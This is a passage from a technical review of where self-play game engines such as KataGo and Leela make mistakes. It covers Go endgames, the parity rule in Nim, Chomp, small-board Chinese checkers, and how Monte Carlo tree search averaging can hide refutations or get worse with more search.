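Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used this solver to grade KataGo's moves. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, but usually has only one or two winning moves. They also used versions of the same problems in which the areas are more clearly separated.

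Two larger sets were easier. The first contained 126 positions, which the solver produced by playing nine of the modified problems to the end. The second contained 371 positions from reduced versions of one problem, C.11. The table shows how often KataGo chose a correct move with a strong and a weak network, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
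|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Separating the areas raised the strong network's score by less than one problem out of 22, so unclear boundaries were probably not its main difficulty. The larger sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. The problems also get simpler as the solver plays them out and fewer points remain in dispute.

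These percentages don't measure how often KataGo spoils an ordinary endgame, because the 22 problems are unusually hard ones from a textbook and the 126 positions come from only nine lines of play. In the reduced C.11 set, the one position that KataGo never solved was already lost for the player to move, so its choice there could lose points but not change the winner.

Husna and Müller also played KataGo against the solver, with KataGo using the strong network and 500 visits per move. KataGo won every game from the reduced C.11 positions and 90.8 percent of those from the perfect-game positions.

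A success rate of 98.3 percent per move is consistent with one of 90.8 percent per game, because a player with an error rate of 1.7 percent would spoil about 9 percent of its wins after five or six decisions. However, many of the games started from different points on the same line of play, so KataGo could have lost several of them by misjudging the same position. Its losses may therefore come from only a few separate weaknesses.

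### Why KataGo has trouble with corridors

Some of KataGo's mistakes came in endgames that look simple, especially those with several long corridors. A corridor is a narrow passage of empty points that the opponent can enter from one end, reducing the territory a little with each move. Moves into two long corridors are worth almost the same, but when White can win by only half a point, playing the slightly smaller one first can lose the game.

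Husna and Müller found that the network had not learned the correct relative values of these moves. KataGo often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less.

The problem may be related to how KataGo chooses among winning moves. In 345 of the reduced C.11 positions, one move had the best incentive. The strong network kept the best possible result in all of them, but it chose a move with the best incentive only 72.8 percent of the time. A search of 100 visits raised this rate only to 73.8 percent.

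The gap is similar in positions from perfect games, where the search raised the share of moves that kept the best result from 92.6 to 97.6 percent, but the share with the best incentive only from 82.4 to 85.0 percent.

Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo seems to search for any win and is less sensitive to small differences in the size of moves. Choosing a smaller move is not a mistake if it still wins. But a player that ranks moves only roughly needs some margin for error, and the half-point problems leave none. They did not run the experiments needed to show why KataGo misses the largest move.

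### The parity rule in Nim

Nim is also made of independent parts, but they combine by a very different rule. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones. Then count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

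| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A Nim position is lost for the player to move if, when the heap sizes are written in binary one above another, every column has an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the twos column has an odd number, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and an even number of 1s in every column. The other 11 legal moves lose.

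The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap. If all the columns are even, any move makes at least one of them odd. If some column is odd, the player can always restore the balance by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns, which makes the heap smaller. An empty board is balanced, so the player who keeps restoring the balance takes the last counter.

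Mathematicians call the combined result of these columns the *nim-sum*. Calculating it requires finding the parity of a count, which is whether the count is odd or even. A computer can do this almost instantly, but parity is hard for neural networks to learn from examples because changing any single digit reverses the answer.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, point out that a partial view of a Nim position gives no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a good guess. Neural networks do well when there are many small clues that are each roughly right, and Nim has no such clues.

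### What happens as heaps are added

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger games added heaps of 11 and 13. The researchers compared the networks' outputs with the parity rule.

| Heaps | Positions in the game | Simulations per move | Value estimate has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
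| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The 90 percent figure for the five-heap game is no better than a network would get by always predicting a win. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the position lost, so 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. With six or seven heaps, at least nine in ten positions are also won, so the trained networks did much worse than they would have by always predicting a win.

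The policy is a better test of whether the agents learned the rule. With five heaps, its top move was right roughly 40 percent of the time, far more often than a random move. With seven heaps, it was hardly better than random.

When Zhou and Riis rated the seven-heap agent against its own earlier versions, its rating rose for about 420 rounds of training, even though the agent had not learned to tell good moves from bad ones in most positions.

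A longer search did not make up for this. The opening position with seven heaps has three winning moves, including taking seven counters from the heap of 11 and taking eleven from the heap of 13. After more than four million simulations, these two moves together had received less than 2 percent of the visits, although there are only 49 legal moves. Zhou and Riis list the third winning move as taking seven counters from the heap of 9, but by the parity rule the correct number is three, so their results don't show how the search treated the correct move.

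Four million simulations is more than six times the number of positions in the game, so a program working backwards from the end of the game could have solved every position with less computation.

### Is parity really the cause?

Zhou and Riis ran two experiments to test whether parity caused the difficulty. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored separate values for each position. On the five-heap board, the table's policy reached about 80 percent accuracy, roughly twice the network's. The rest of the training method was the same, so much of the difficulty must come from how the network generalises from one position to another.

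The second experiment changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps, which removes parity from the game. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds.

Both results support the parity explanation, but neither proves it. The lookup table had only 3,840 positions to store and was still wrong on about a fifth of them, so the network was not the only source of error. The changed game is also simpler than Nim in every respect, since one short rule covers every position. Zhou and Riis used a network that processes the heaps in order, although order doesn't matter in Nim, and they acknowledge that another design might learn faster.

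They also distinguish between a "champion", who gets the right result from the starting position, and an "expert", who plays every position correctly. One of their examples has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the large heap. After that, every heap has one counter, so the players' choices can't affect the result. An agent can become a champion by memorising this one move. To become an expert, it must also know how to play the heap of two with any number of the other heaps left, which requires working out whether that number is odd or even.

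### Showing the network the previous position

In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) tried to make the problem easier by giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. Perfect play depends only on the current position, so a perfect player doesn't need the previous one, but it can save the network most of the calculation.

In the earlier example, a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5. If the opponent reduces the heap of 5 to 2, all three of its binary digits change, from 101 to 010. The player can restore the balance by changing the same three digits in the heap of 4, which turns 100 into 011, or 3. The player therefore takes one counter from that heap, leaving 1, 3 and 2. However many heaps there are, the player only has to look at the heap that changed and find another in which to change the same digits.

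Riis also proved that networks given only the current position can't play Nim perfectly at every board size if they have a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, and grow only moderately with the board. Riis models such a network as a shallow circuit of simple logic gates, and mathematicians have proved that these circuits can't calculate parity for long inputs.

The proof doesn't apply to any particular small board, because a large enough network could handle any one of them. It therefore doesn't by itself explain why seven heaps were too many for Zhou and Riis's agent. The proof also depends on how one models a network. Circuits that can take exact majority votes can calculate parity, so Riis has to argue that real networks learn only approximate majority votes.

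To test the idea, Riis trained networks on a million examples from Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Each example began with a perfect move that left a balanced position, followed by a random reply. The network had to find a move that restored the balance, and the training labels included every correct move. A network given only the current position got about 8 percent right, close to chance. When a network was also given the balanced position from before the reply, its accuracy stayed near 54 percent for a while, then rose to over 99.9 percent.

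Riis supplied perfect labels instead of using self-play, and reports that training from the results of games remains difficult. The test always started from a balanced position, so the network never had to find the balance by itself. If both players have gone wrong, or the game has just begun, the difference between the last two positions doesn't reveal the winning move.

That limitation probably explains some of the results in complete games. Riis started the games from random positions and entered ten saved versions of each network, including early ones. Without search, the networks with two positions won 59.6 percent of 1,000 games against those with one. With 200 simulations per move, they won 79.5 percent of 200 games. Both advantages are clear but far smaller than the gap between 8 and 99.9 percent would suggest.

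### Chomp on square and rectangular boards

Chomp also gives both players the same moves, but nobody knows a simple rule for winning it on every board. A player chooses a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and the player who takes it loses.

Square boards are an exception. The first player can take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. After that, whenever the opponent moves in the row or the column, the first player makes the same move in the other. This works for the same reason that leaving two equal heaps wins in Nim.

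The AlphaZero-style agent that Kong and colleagues trained found this strategy on both the 9×9 and the 10×10 board. In one self-play game on each, the agent chose correctly in every won position it reached, 9 on the smaller board and 10 on the larger. These games show that the agent could win from the opening against itself, but they don't test positions in which the two arms are unequal in unfamiliar ways or a large part of the board remains.

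Adding a single column removes the symmetry, and the agent then did much worse. Kong and colleagues collected 60 self-play games on each rectangular board and checked every move made from a won position:

| Board | One position as input | Three recent positions as input |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10 | 60.9% correct (487 of 800) | 48.3% correct (272 of 563) |
| 10×11 | 47.4% correct (484 of 1,021) | 46.3% correct (317 of 685) |

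These percentages measure mistakes more directly than the Connect Four results from the same paper. Any move that keeps the win counts as correct, even if it is not the fastest. Every won position is a decision position, because taking the poisoned square is always legal and always loses. The standard agent therefore made a mistake in 39 percent of decision positions on the smaller board and 53 percent on the larger one.

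The agent's first move was a mistake in all 60 games on each board. Only two of the 90 possible first moves win on the 9×10 board, and only one of 110 wins on the 10×11 board. Over whole games, the agent got about half its decisions right, which is still much better than a random player.

Showing the agent its three most recent positions did not improve its play, and made it worse on the 9×10 board. Kong and colleagues suggest that a difference between the games explains this. In Nim, a move changes one heap, and the player needs to know the size of that change to reply. A Chomp move can remove a large block of squares, and comparing the boards before and after gives no similar rule for the reply.

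The training also differed, since Riis's networks learned from perfect labels while Kong and colleagues' agents had only ten rounds of 700 self-play games. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the game from that of weaker training. A lack of network capacity is an unlikely cause on the 10×11 board, because the version trained with a solver's help made no mistakes there in 60 games from the opening.

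### Small-board Chinese checkers

Self-play worked much better in Chinese checkers, in which players race to move all their pieces to the opposite corner by stepping or by jumping over other pieces. *Evaluating AlphaZero in a Strongly Solved Game* (Karki, 2024) trained agents on a 4×4 board with three pieces per player and a 5×5 board with six. The larger game has 9.6 billion positions, nearly 15,000 times as many as seven-heap Nim.

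The first player wins with perfect play. Karki let the agents move first against a perfect player and varied the number of simulations they could use for each move:

| Board and stage of training | Wins, 128 simulations | Wins, 512 simulations | Wins, 2,048 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, after 1 round | 27% | 32% | 30% |
| 4×4, after 50 rounds | 66% | 69% | 88% |
| 5×5, after 60 hours | 82% | 85% | 81% |
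| 5×5, after 70 hours | 96% | 100% | 99% |

The agent did better on the larger board, perhaps because it trained for longer and on faster hardware. Its results also went up and down during training, so the last row may partly reflect training having stopped at a high point.

Like the Hex solver, Karki's perfect player puts up little resistance when it is losing, because it then moves at random. After one round of training on the 4×4 board, the agent won about 30 percent of games against the perfect player but at most 2 percent against an imperfect program that kept searching for good moves. After 50 rounds, it won 86 to 91 percent against the imperfect program but, with 128 simulations, only 66 percent against the perfect player, which never gives up a winning position.

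Even on these small boards, the agent's moves were most accurate in positions it had seen in training, less accurate in positions one move away from those, and least accurate in random decision positions.

Karki then built an opponent that steered the agent towards positions it played badly. Over a series of games, the agent made 56 mistakes with 32 simulations per move and 7 with 2,048. The number of different positions in which it made mistakes fell less sharply, from 13 to 4. With 32 simulations, 44 of the 56 mistakes came from four positions, all one move away from its training data.

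Only about 75 percent of the game results in the agent's training data matched the true value of the position, because both sides made mistakes in self-play. Even so, on the 5×5 board its value estimates became more accurate than those results, both in positions it had seen and in neighbouring ones. A network can average out wrong labels when similar positions tend to have the same winner. But in Nim, a change of one counter can reverse the result, and Zhou and Riis report, citing earlier work, that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network that is learning parity no better than guessing.

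## When does search correct a mistake, and when does it introduce one?

Search corrects a mistake when its value estimates rank the moves better than the policy does, and it can introduce one when they rank the moves worse. In simple chess endings, search corrects far more mistakes than it introduces, and 1,600 simulations per move cut Leela's mistakes from 47,581 to 89. But in some positions a longer search gives a worse answer than a shorter one.

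### How the search picks the next move to examine

At every position in its tree, an AlphaZero-style search follows the move with the highest total of two terms, Q and U. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the rule in full:

chosen move = the a with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

U(s, a) = C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base) + c_init

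Here s is the position and a is a legal move. Q(s, a) is the average value returned by earlier simulations through that move, from the point of view of the player to move. P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives the move. N(s, a) is the number of simulations through the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in the position. C(s) controls how much the search explores and grows slowly with the number of visits, and c_base and c_init are fixed settings.

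U is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the move receives more visits. Suppose C is 2 and the policy gives a move a probability of 10 percent. If half of the first 100 simulations went through the move, its bonus is 0.2 × 10/51, or about 0.04. If half of the first 1,600 did, the bonus is 0.2 × 40/801, or about 0.01. As the bonus shrinks, the policy has less influence on which move is visited, and the average values increasingly determine the choice.

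*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets the rule as an approximate compromise between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the policy.

A move that looks bad still gets some visits, because its bonus grows as the search visits other moves. With the same settings, a move whose average value is 0.1 below the leader's gets at most about 80 of 1,600 simulations, and at most about 800 of 160,000. Running a hundred times as many simulations raises this limit only tenfold, so if the low average is wrong, the search may take a long time to correct it.

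### When value estimates overrule the policy

Haque recorded how these quantities changed while Leela searched individual endgame positions. For four of these positions, the table gives the policy probability of a winning move and a drawing move, and the network's value estimate for the position after each move. A perfect value estimate would be 1 for the winning moves and 0 for the drawing ones.

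| Ending | Winning move | Drawing move | Leela's choice with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | Qg1: policy 0.0974, value 0.3477 | Qa1: policy 0.1065, value 0.0067 | right after a few simulations |
| Queen against queen | Kb5: policy 0.0728, value 0.2707 | Kd6: policy 0.0702, value 0.2834 | wrong with 400, right with 800 |
| Rook against pawn | Kd3: policy 0.2838, value 0.8501 | Kc3: policy 0.3229, value 0.9144 | wrong until about 12,000 |
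| Pawn against pawn | d4: policy 0.3563, value 0.1053 | Kb3: policy 0.3480, value 0.1457 | wrong until about 2,700 |

In the position where Black can give check with Qg1 or Qa1, the policy slightly prefers Qa1, so without search Leela plays it and misses the win. This preference matters very little once the search begins. If C is 2 and each check has had one of the first ten simulations, Qa1's bonus is larger by only 0.03, while Qg1's value is higher by 0.34. Qg1 takes the lead within a few simulations and keeps it. Its estimated value of 0.3477 is far too low for a forced win, but it only has to be higher than Qa1's. Mate is also just five single moves away, so the search can soon reach it.

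In the other queen ending, by contrast, search introduced a mistake before correcting it. White's king stands between White's queen and Black's king, so moving it to b5 or d6 uncovers a check. The policy narrowly favours Kb5, which wins, but the value estimate narrowly favours Kd6, which draws. The positions after Kd6 also looked better for the first 400 simulations, so a search of that length chose Kd6. The estimates after Kb5 improved as the search went deeper, and with 800 simulations Leela chose Kb5 again.

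In all four positions, a short search chose the move with the higher initial value estimate, whichever move the policy preferred.

### Errors deeper in the tree

In the rook-against-pawn ending, White's pawn is one step from promotion, but Black's rook is giving check. White can win by moving the king to d3 or d5, though mate is 59 single moves away. Both the policy and the value estimate favour moving it to c3, which only draws.

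One wrong estimate could not mislead the search for long, because it is only one number in an average over thousands of simulations. Leela must also have overrated many of the positions that follow Kc3, because the average value of Kc3 remained the highest for 6,000 simulations. Kd3 then had the higher average, but Leela did not choose it until about 12,000 simulations. This is probably because Leela plays the move with the most visits, and Kc3 already had thousands more than Kd3.

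The errors are easier to locate in the pawn ending. White's king is on a3 and its pawn on d2, while Black's king is on b1 and its pawn on g7. If White starts with d4, both pawns become queens. White then gives three checks in a row, the last from a1, where White's queen attacks Black's queen through the king. The king has to move aside, and White takes the queen.

That final check comes 15 single moves after the starting position. The network rated the positions on this line as close to draws before the check and above 0.99 after it. Until the search reached the check, almost every simulation through d4 therefore returned a value that was much too low. The average for d4 rose sharply at about 2,200 simulations, and Leela played d4 from about 2,700. The average responds slowly because it still includes the old values. If 1,000 simulations have returned 0.1 and the next 400 return 0.99, the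 average is only 0.35.

Haque's most extreme case comes from the five-piece ending with king, queen and rook against king and queen. White is in check and has two winning replies, Re5 and Kd4, and three drawing ones. Both the policy and the value estimate ranked Re5 first, so search had nothing to correct.

| Simulations | Leela's preferred move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 36 | Re5 | win |
| from 37, and still at 1,600 | Kd6 | draw |
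| 3,753 to 80,187 | Kc6 | draw |
| more than 80,187 | Kd4 | win |

The first estimates were right, so the errors must come from later positions. Haque argues that search does harm in such cases because the value estimates are consistently wrong throughout the part of the tree it explores. The move that search finally ranked first was not the one Leela had started with.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the improvements that search finds as the main thing for a network to learn from. But in a position like this one, the 800 simulations used in a Leela training game would train the policy to prefer a drawing move to the winning move it already favoured.

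Leela can choose a winning move even when mate is far away. In the longest win of the same ending, mate is 131 single moves away. The policy and value estimates both favoured a winning king move, Kb3, and Leela chose it throughout the search. Another king move, Ka1, allows mate in one. Its policy probability and value estimate were both so low that the search visited it only twice, and found the mate on the second visit, after 1,276 simulations.

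### Why averaging can hide a refutation

One strong reply is enough to refute a move, but an average also includes the weaker replies. Suppose White makes a move to which Black has ten replies. Nine favor White, with a value of 0.5 each, and the tenth wins for Black, with a value of −1. The true value of White's move is therefore −1, but if the search tries each reply once, the average is 0.35.

The selection rule gradually corrects this, because it also picks Black's moves and favours those that are good for Black. But even after 90 visits to the nine weak replies and 210 to the winning one, the average is −0.55. Alpha-beta search gives White's move a value of −1 as soon as it examines the tenth reply. The problem gets worse when the refutation takes several moves, since each step adds alternatives whose values are averaged into the result.

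Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied such refutations in chess. They called a position a *trap* if the player who has just moved into it faces a short forced loss. An exhaustive search can detect a level-5 trap by looking six single moves ahead from the position before the bad move.

Traps were common even in strong play. In about 12 percent of the grandmaster games the researchers sampled, the player to move after 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately, could fall into a shallow trap. The researchers suggest that Go has far fewer traps because its players win by building territory instead of capturing one decisive piece. This may help explain why Monte Carlo tree search succeeded in Go long before it did in chess.

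They tested UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses averages and an exploration bonus but no policy. A move into a trap should have a value close to −1:

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the losing move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. These are single boards, so they illustrate the problem without showing how often UCT would lose.

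The researchers then started UCT inside the trap, so every simulation had to explore it. At level 3, the value soon fell to −1. At level 5, it stayed above −0.15, even with ten times as many nodes as exhaustive search needed. At level 7, UCT found the forced loss in some runs but not others. Nearly 70 percent of its simulations at level 5 and nearly 95 percent at level 7 followed promising lines past the end of the trap, where the game should already have been over.

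Leela has an advantage over UCT because its network may immediately evaluate a lost position as lost or give the refutation a high probability. When the network does neither, Leela averages its results as UCT does.

### A puzzle that Leela missed after 60 million nodes

Plaskett's Puzzle is a composed chess endgame that became famous in 1987, when several grandmasters at a tournament failed to solve it and former world champion Mikhail Tal eventually did. White can force mate in 15 moves. White starts with a knight check on f6 and sacrifices that knight two moves later, when already behind in material.

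Maharaj and colleagues gave a corrected version of the puzzle to Leela and Stockfish 14. After 60 million nodes, Leela had not found the mate and gave the knight check a winning chance of only 4.9 percent. It had spent 92.5 percent of its search on a knight capture on e3 and 7.4 percent on the check. The policy initially favored the capture, giving it a probability of 15.8 percent and the check 7.4 percent. The search then continued to favor the capture because the check had low values, since the sacrifice looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

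Stockfish found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions, which took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Its alpha-beta search is also selective, since it searches less deeply after moves that seem unpromising, and at an earlier stage the winning move was not among its top five. But Stockfish kept searching deeper, and once it had established the mate, the move received the full value of a win. The researchers estimated that Leela had received 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, based on the usual difference in speed between the two engines in tournaments.

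Leela may have been close to the solution. When the researchers played the first move for it, it found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, compared with about 500 million for Stockfish. In the failed search, it had spent 7.4 percent of its 60 million nodes, or about 4.4 million, on that move. At the same rate, it would have spent 5.5 million nodes on the move after a total of about 74 million.

This 2021 test used one unusually hard puzzle. It shows that a strong self-play engine can miss a forced win after an enormous search, but not how often this happens in ordinary games.

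### KataGo's results with more search

Husna and Müller found a similar problem in Go endgames. They started with 100 visits per move and doubled the number ten times, to 102,400. KataGo's weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60 percent of the hard textbook problems at the highest setting. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

The decline may involve only a few positions, since each of the two textbook sets has 22 problems and one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. But if KataGo's value estimates had been reliable, it should have kept improving. Husna and Müller conclude that in several positions it chose a correct move more or less by chance, even with a large search.

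They followed two problems beyond 200,000 visits. In C.3, only K1 wins. Different searches chose J13, E5 and F11, all of which lose. J13 started with a high policy probability but fell back, while F11 started low and rose. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at below 40 percent after each of these moves, including K1, so its estimates never showed that the position was won.

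In the modified version of C.11, KataGo made the opposite error and gave losing moves high chances of winning. After about 1,600 visits it began to choose P9, one of the four winning moves, but P9's value later fell and the search settled on C5, which loses.

In both problems, the estimates for winning and losing moves were too close for averaging to separate them reliably. More visits reduced random variation in the averages but did not remove the underlying error.

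### Can search get worse even with perfect estimates?

In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed that averaging alone can cause this kind of decline. They designed artificial games in which every position is won for one side. When that side is to move, at least one move keeps the win, and a setting called the critical rate determines how likely each other move is to be a mistake. At a critical rate of 1, the winning side always has exactly one correct move.

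They proved that UCT can get worse with more search in such a game, even if it knows the true value of every position it visits. The proof assumes a very large exploration bonus, which spreads the search evenly. If every position has two legal moves, then far down the tree the first player is winning in about two-thirds of the positions where that player is to move, and in about one-third of those where the opponent is to move. These proportions are almost the same after a correct first move as after a wrong one. They differ more near the top of the tree, so a small search can distinguish the two moves. As the search grows, deeper positions make up most of the average UCT uses to compare moves, and the difference shrinks.

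The bonus in the proof is unrealistically large. For a search of 100 nodes, its constant would have to be about 330, while AlphaZero-style programs use single-digit constants. But the researchers also ran experiments with smaller constants and with imperfect estimates modelled on Stockfish's. At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT worse under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the result depended on the other settings, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared.

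Alpha-beta search also got worse in many of these games, so averaging isn't the only possible cause. When neighbouring positions have unrelated values, an imperfect estimate at the end of a line gives little information about the move that led there.

Chess may contain parts that resemble these games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches in place of exact values and found critical rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. This figure is rough because they counted every position as a win for one side, even if it was a draw. They did not test whether UCT gets worse in chess itself. Haque's five-piece ending is a confirmed example from a real game, since a tablebase shows the choice was right at 36 simulations and wrong at 37.

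### What the convergence proofs promise

UCT is proven to find the best move if it has unlimited time to search. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, a 2007 paper by Coquelin and Munos, explains that the growing bonus eventually brings the search back to every move, however bad it looks. The search then reaches the end of every line, where results are exact. Near the end of the game, the best moves come to account for most of each average, which corrects the averages one step earlier, and so on back to the current position.

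The proof sets no useful limit on how long UCT takes to settle on the best line. Coquelin and Munos showed that it may need an astronomical number of simulations. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in that argument and extends it to AlphaZero's selection rule.

Their example is a chain of decisions with no opponent. With 20 decisions, the player can stop at once for a reward of 0.95, stop one step later for 0.90, and so on down to 0. Continuing all 20 times earns 1. The search first finds rewards that fall with each further step, so it keeps returning to the early exits. If the policy gives both choices the same probability, AlphaZero's rule needs more than 10^200 simulations to reach the best reward for the first time. An exhaustive search would examine about a million sequences of choices (2^20).

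The example was designed to be difficult. A trained policy might favour continuing, and the bound doesn't apply to a program that avoids revisiting finished lines. Nguyen and Ramanujan also point out that a win can't be hidden in quite this way in a two-player game, because a winning strategy must answer every defence and so leads to many winning endings.

Real searches fall between the guarantee and the worst case. In the three endings where Haque extended a failed search beyond 1,600 simulations, Leela eventually found a winning move. KataGo had not solved C.3 after more than 200,000 visits. A program's current choice also doesn't show whether it has searched enough. In the five-piece ending, Leela chose a winning move after 36 simulations, dropped it at the next one, and needed about 80,000 more to find another.

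## In which positions do the mistakes cluster?

Where mistakes cluster depends on whether the agent searches. Without search, trained networks are least reliable in unusual positions, including some where the game is nearly over. Search corrects most of those mistakes, and the rest are mainly in positions where the result becomes clear only many moves later. Drawn positions are also especially easy to misplay in endings that one side usually wins.

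These patterns could have two causes. A network may play a position badly because it saw few similar ones in training, or because most legal moves are wrong and any player would find it hard. Most published measurements can't show which cause is responsible.

### Positions that are rare in the tablebase

Haque grouped Leela's endgame mistakes by *decision depth*. In a won position, this is the number of single moves to mate. In a drawn position, it is the number of single moves to mate after the losing move that delays mate longest. For example, if three moves lose, and mate would follow in 15, 15 and 17 single moves, the decision depth is 17.

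Without search, Leela's strong network had its highest error rates at decision depths with few positions in the tablebase. This was true of all six four-piece endings and of the five-piece ending with queen and rook against queen (KQRkq), even at shallow depths, where a position should be easy because mate is only a few moves away.

Chance explains some of the highest rates. In queen against rook (KQkr), the network made mistakes in 0.25 percent of positions overall, so at any depth with fewer than about 400 positions, a single mistake puts the rate above average. But chance would also leave many of the rare depths with no mistakes, so it can't easily explain why seven endings show the same tendency.

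Haque treats the number of tablebase positions at each depth as a training sample size, which suggests that the network had less practice at the rare depths. But that number doesn't show how often Leela met each depth in training. A tablebase holds every legal position once, however unlikely, while self-play games repeat some positions thousands of times and never reach most of the others.

The two counts could differ a lot. Any game that ends in checkmate passes through positions five, three and one single moves from mate, so these may be common in games even if the tablebase has few of them. But a player with queen against rook usually wins the rook first and gives mate later, in a different ending, so short mates with the rook still on the board may be rare in training too. Haque left counting the training positions at each depth to future work.

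The network doesn't receive the decision depth as an input, so having many positions at the same depth can help it only if they look alike or call for similar moves.

### Positions that are rare in training

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four and three other games, with 300 simulations per move. They counted how often each position occurred in the self-play games and ranked the positions from most to least common.

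The frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from the frequencies of words in a language:

S(n) ∝ 1/n^α

Here S(n) is the frequency of the n-th most common position, and α was between about 0.8 and 1.0. The law follows from the way games branch. If players choose at random among seven moves each turn, and every sequence of moves leads to a different position, then each of the seven positions after one move arises in one game in seven, and each of the 49 positions after two moves arises in one game in 49. A position's frequency is then inversely proportional to the number of positions, which gives α = 1. With that value, the 10,000th most common position is a thousand times rarer than the tenth.

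Neumann and Gros used an exact solver to check the networks' value estimates for Connect Four positions. The average error rose steadily as positions became rarer. Larger networks had smaller errors, but their errors rose in a similar way.

The solver needed far less time for rarer positions, because these mostly come late in the game, when fewer continuations remain. The networks were therefore more accurate in positions that are hard to solve by calculation than in easy ones.

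This is better evidence about training than the tablebase counts, but rarer positions in Connect Four also tend to come later in the game. Late positions could be harder for a network for reasons other than rarity, such as that one extra disc can change who wins. Neumann and Gros also left out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the distinct positions in the data.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero for 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check completely. AlphaZero learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, moving first or second. They then compared its value estimate with the true value in every legal position.

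The error is the square of the difference between the network's evaluation and the true value of the position, and it ranges from 0 to 4. An error above 1 means that one player could win and the network rated the other player as ahead. Many positions had errors above 1, and in some the error exceeded 3.5, meaning that the network rated the losing side as almost certain to win. A modified training method produced errors above 3 in 0.6 percent of positions, 6.9 times fewer than AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's share must have been about 4 percent.

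The agent's errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen and colleagues report an average error of 1.44 on these positions, while a program that called every position a draw would never have an error above 1.

The researchers also trained a version of the network that started its games from random positions, so that it visited every position many times. This version made none of the errors above 3. Because the researchers changed how often the network saw the positions, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that seeing positions too rarely causes the worst errors. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* points out that the same remedy is harder to apply in a large game, where a broad sample may consist mostly of positions that don't matter.

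An agent can misjudge a position's value and still play the right move. Grupen and colleagues found many positions in which the network's policy chose the winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. They did not report how often the agent would have chosen a wrong move in the rarely visited positions. Karki counted wrong moves in Chinese checkers and found that the agents were also less accurate in positions they had not met in training.

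Grupen and colleagues looked for weak spots in a trained Connect Four agent by making it play the move it considered worst throughout 100,000 games. These games led to 52,768 different endgame positions in which the value estimate was off by more than 1. The average error in these positions was 2.36, which isn't representative of Connect Four in general because the researchers kept only positions with large errors. They don't report how many endgame positions they checked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

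### Why larger networks got worse at Oware

In Connect Four, larger networks were more accurate. In Oware, a version of awari, Neumann and Gros found that larger networks played better only up to a certain size, beyond which their ratings fell. Agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings, so even the best of these networks had not reached perfect play.

The difference may come from how the games end. A Connect Four board fills up during play, so late positions are varied and each is rare. Many Oware games finish with the same few stones in the same few pits, because the board empties during play. These late positions are among the most common in training, and from around the 164th most common position onward, they make up more than 80 percent of the total.

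The smaller networks predicted the openings well, but their error rose up to tenfold where late positions predominated. The larger networks predicted the late positions better and the openings worse. Accuracy matters more in the opening, where a tree search depends on the network, than near the end of the game, where the search can often find the right move by itself.

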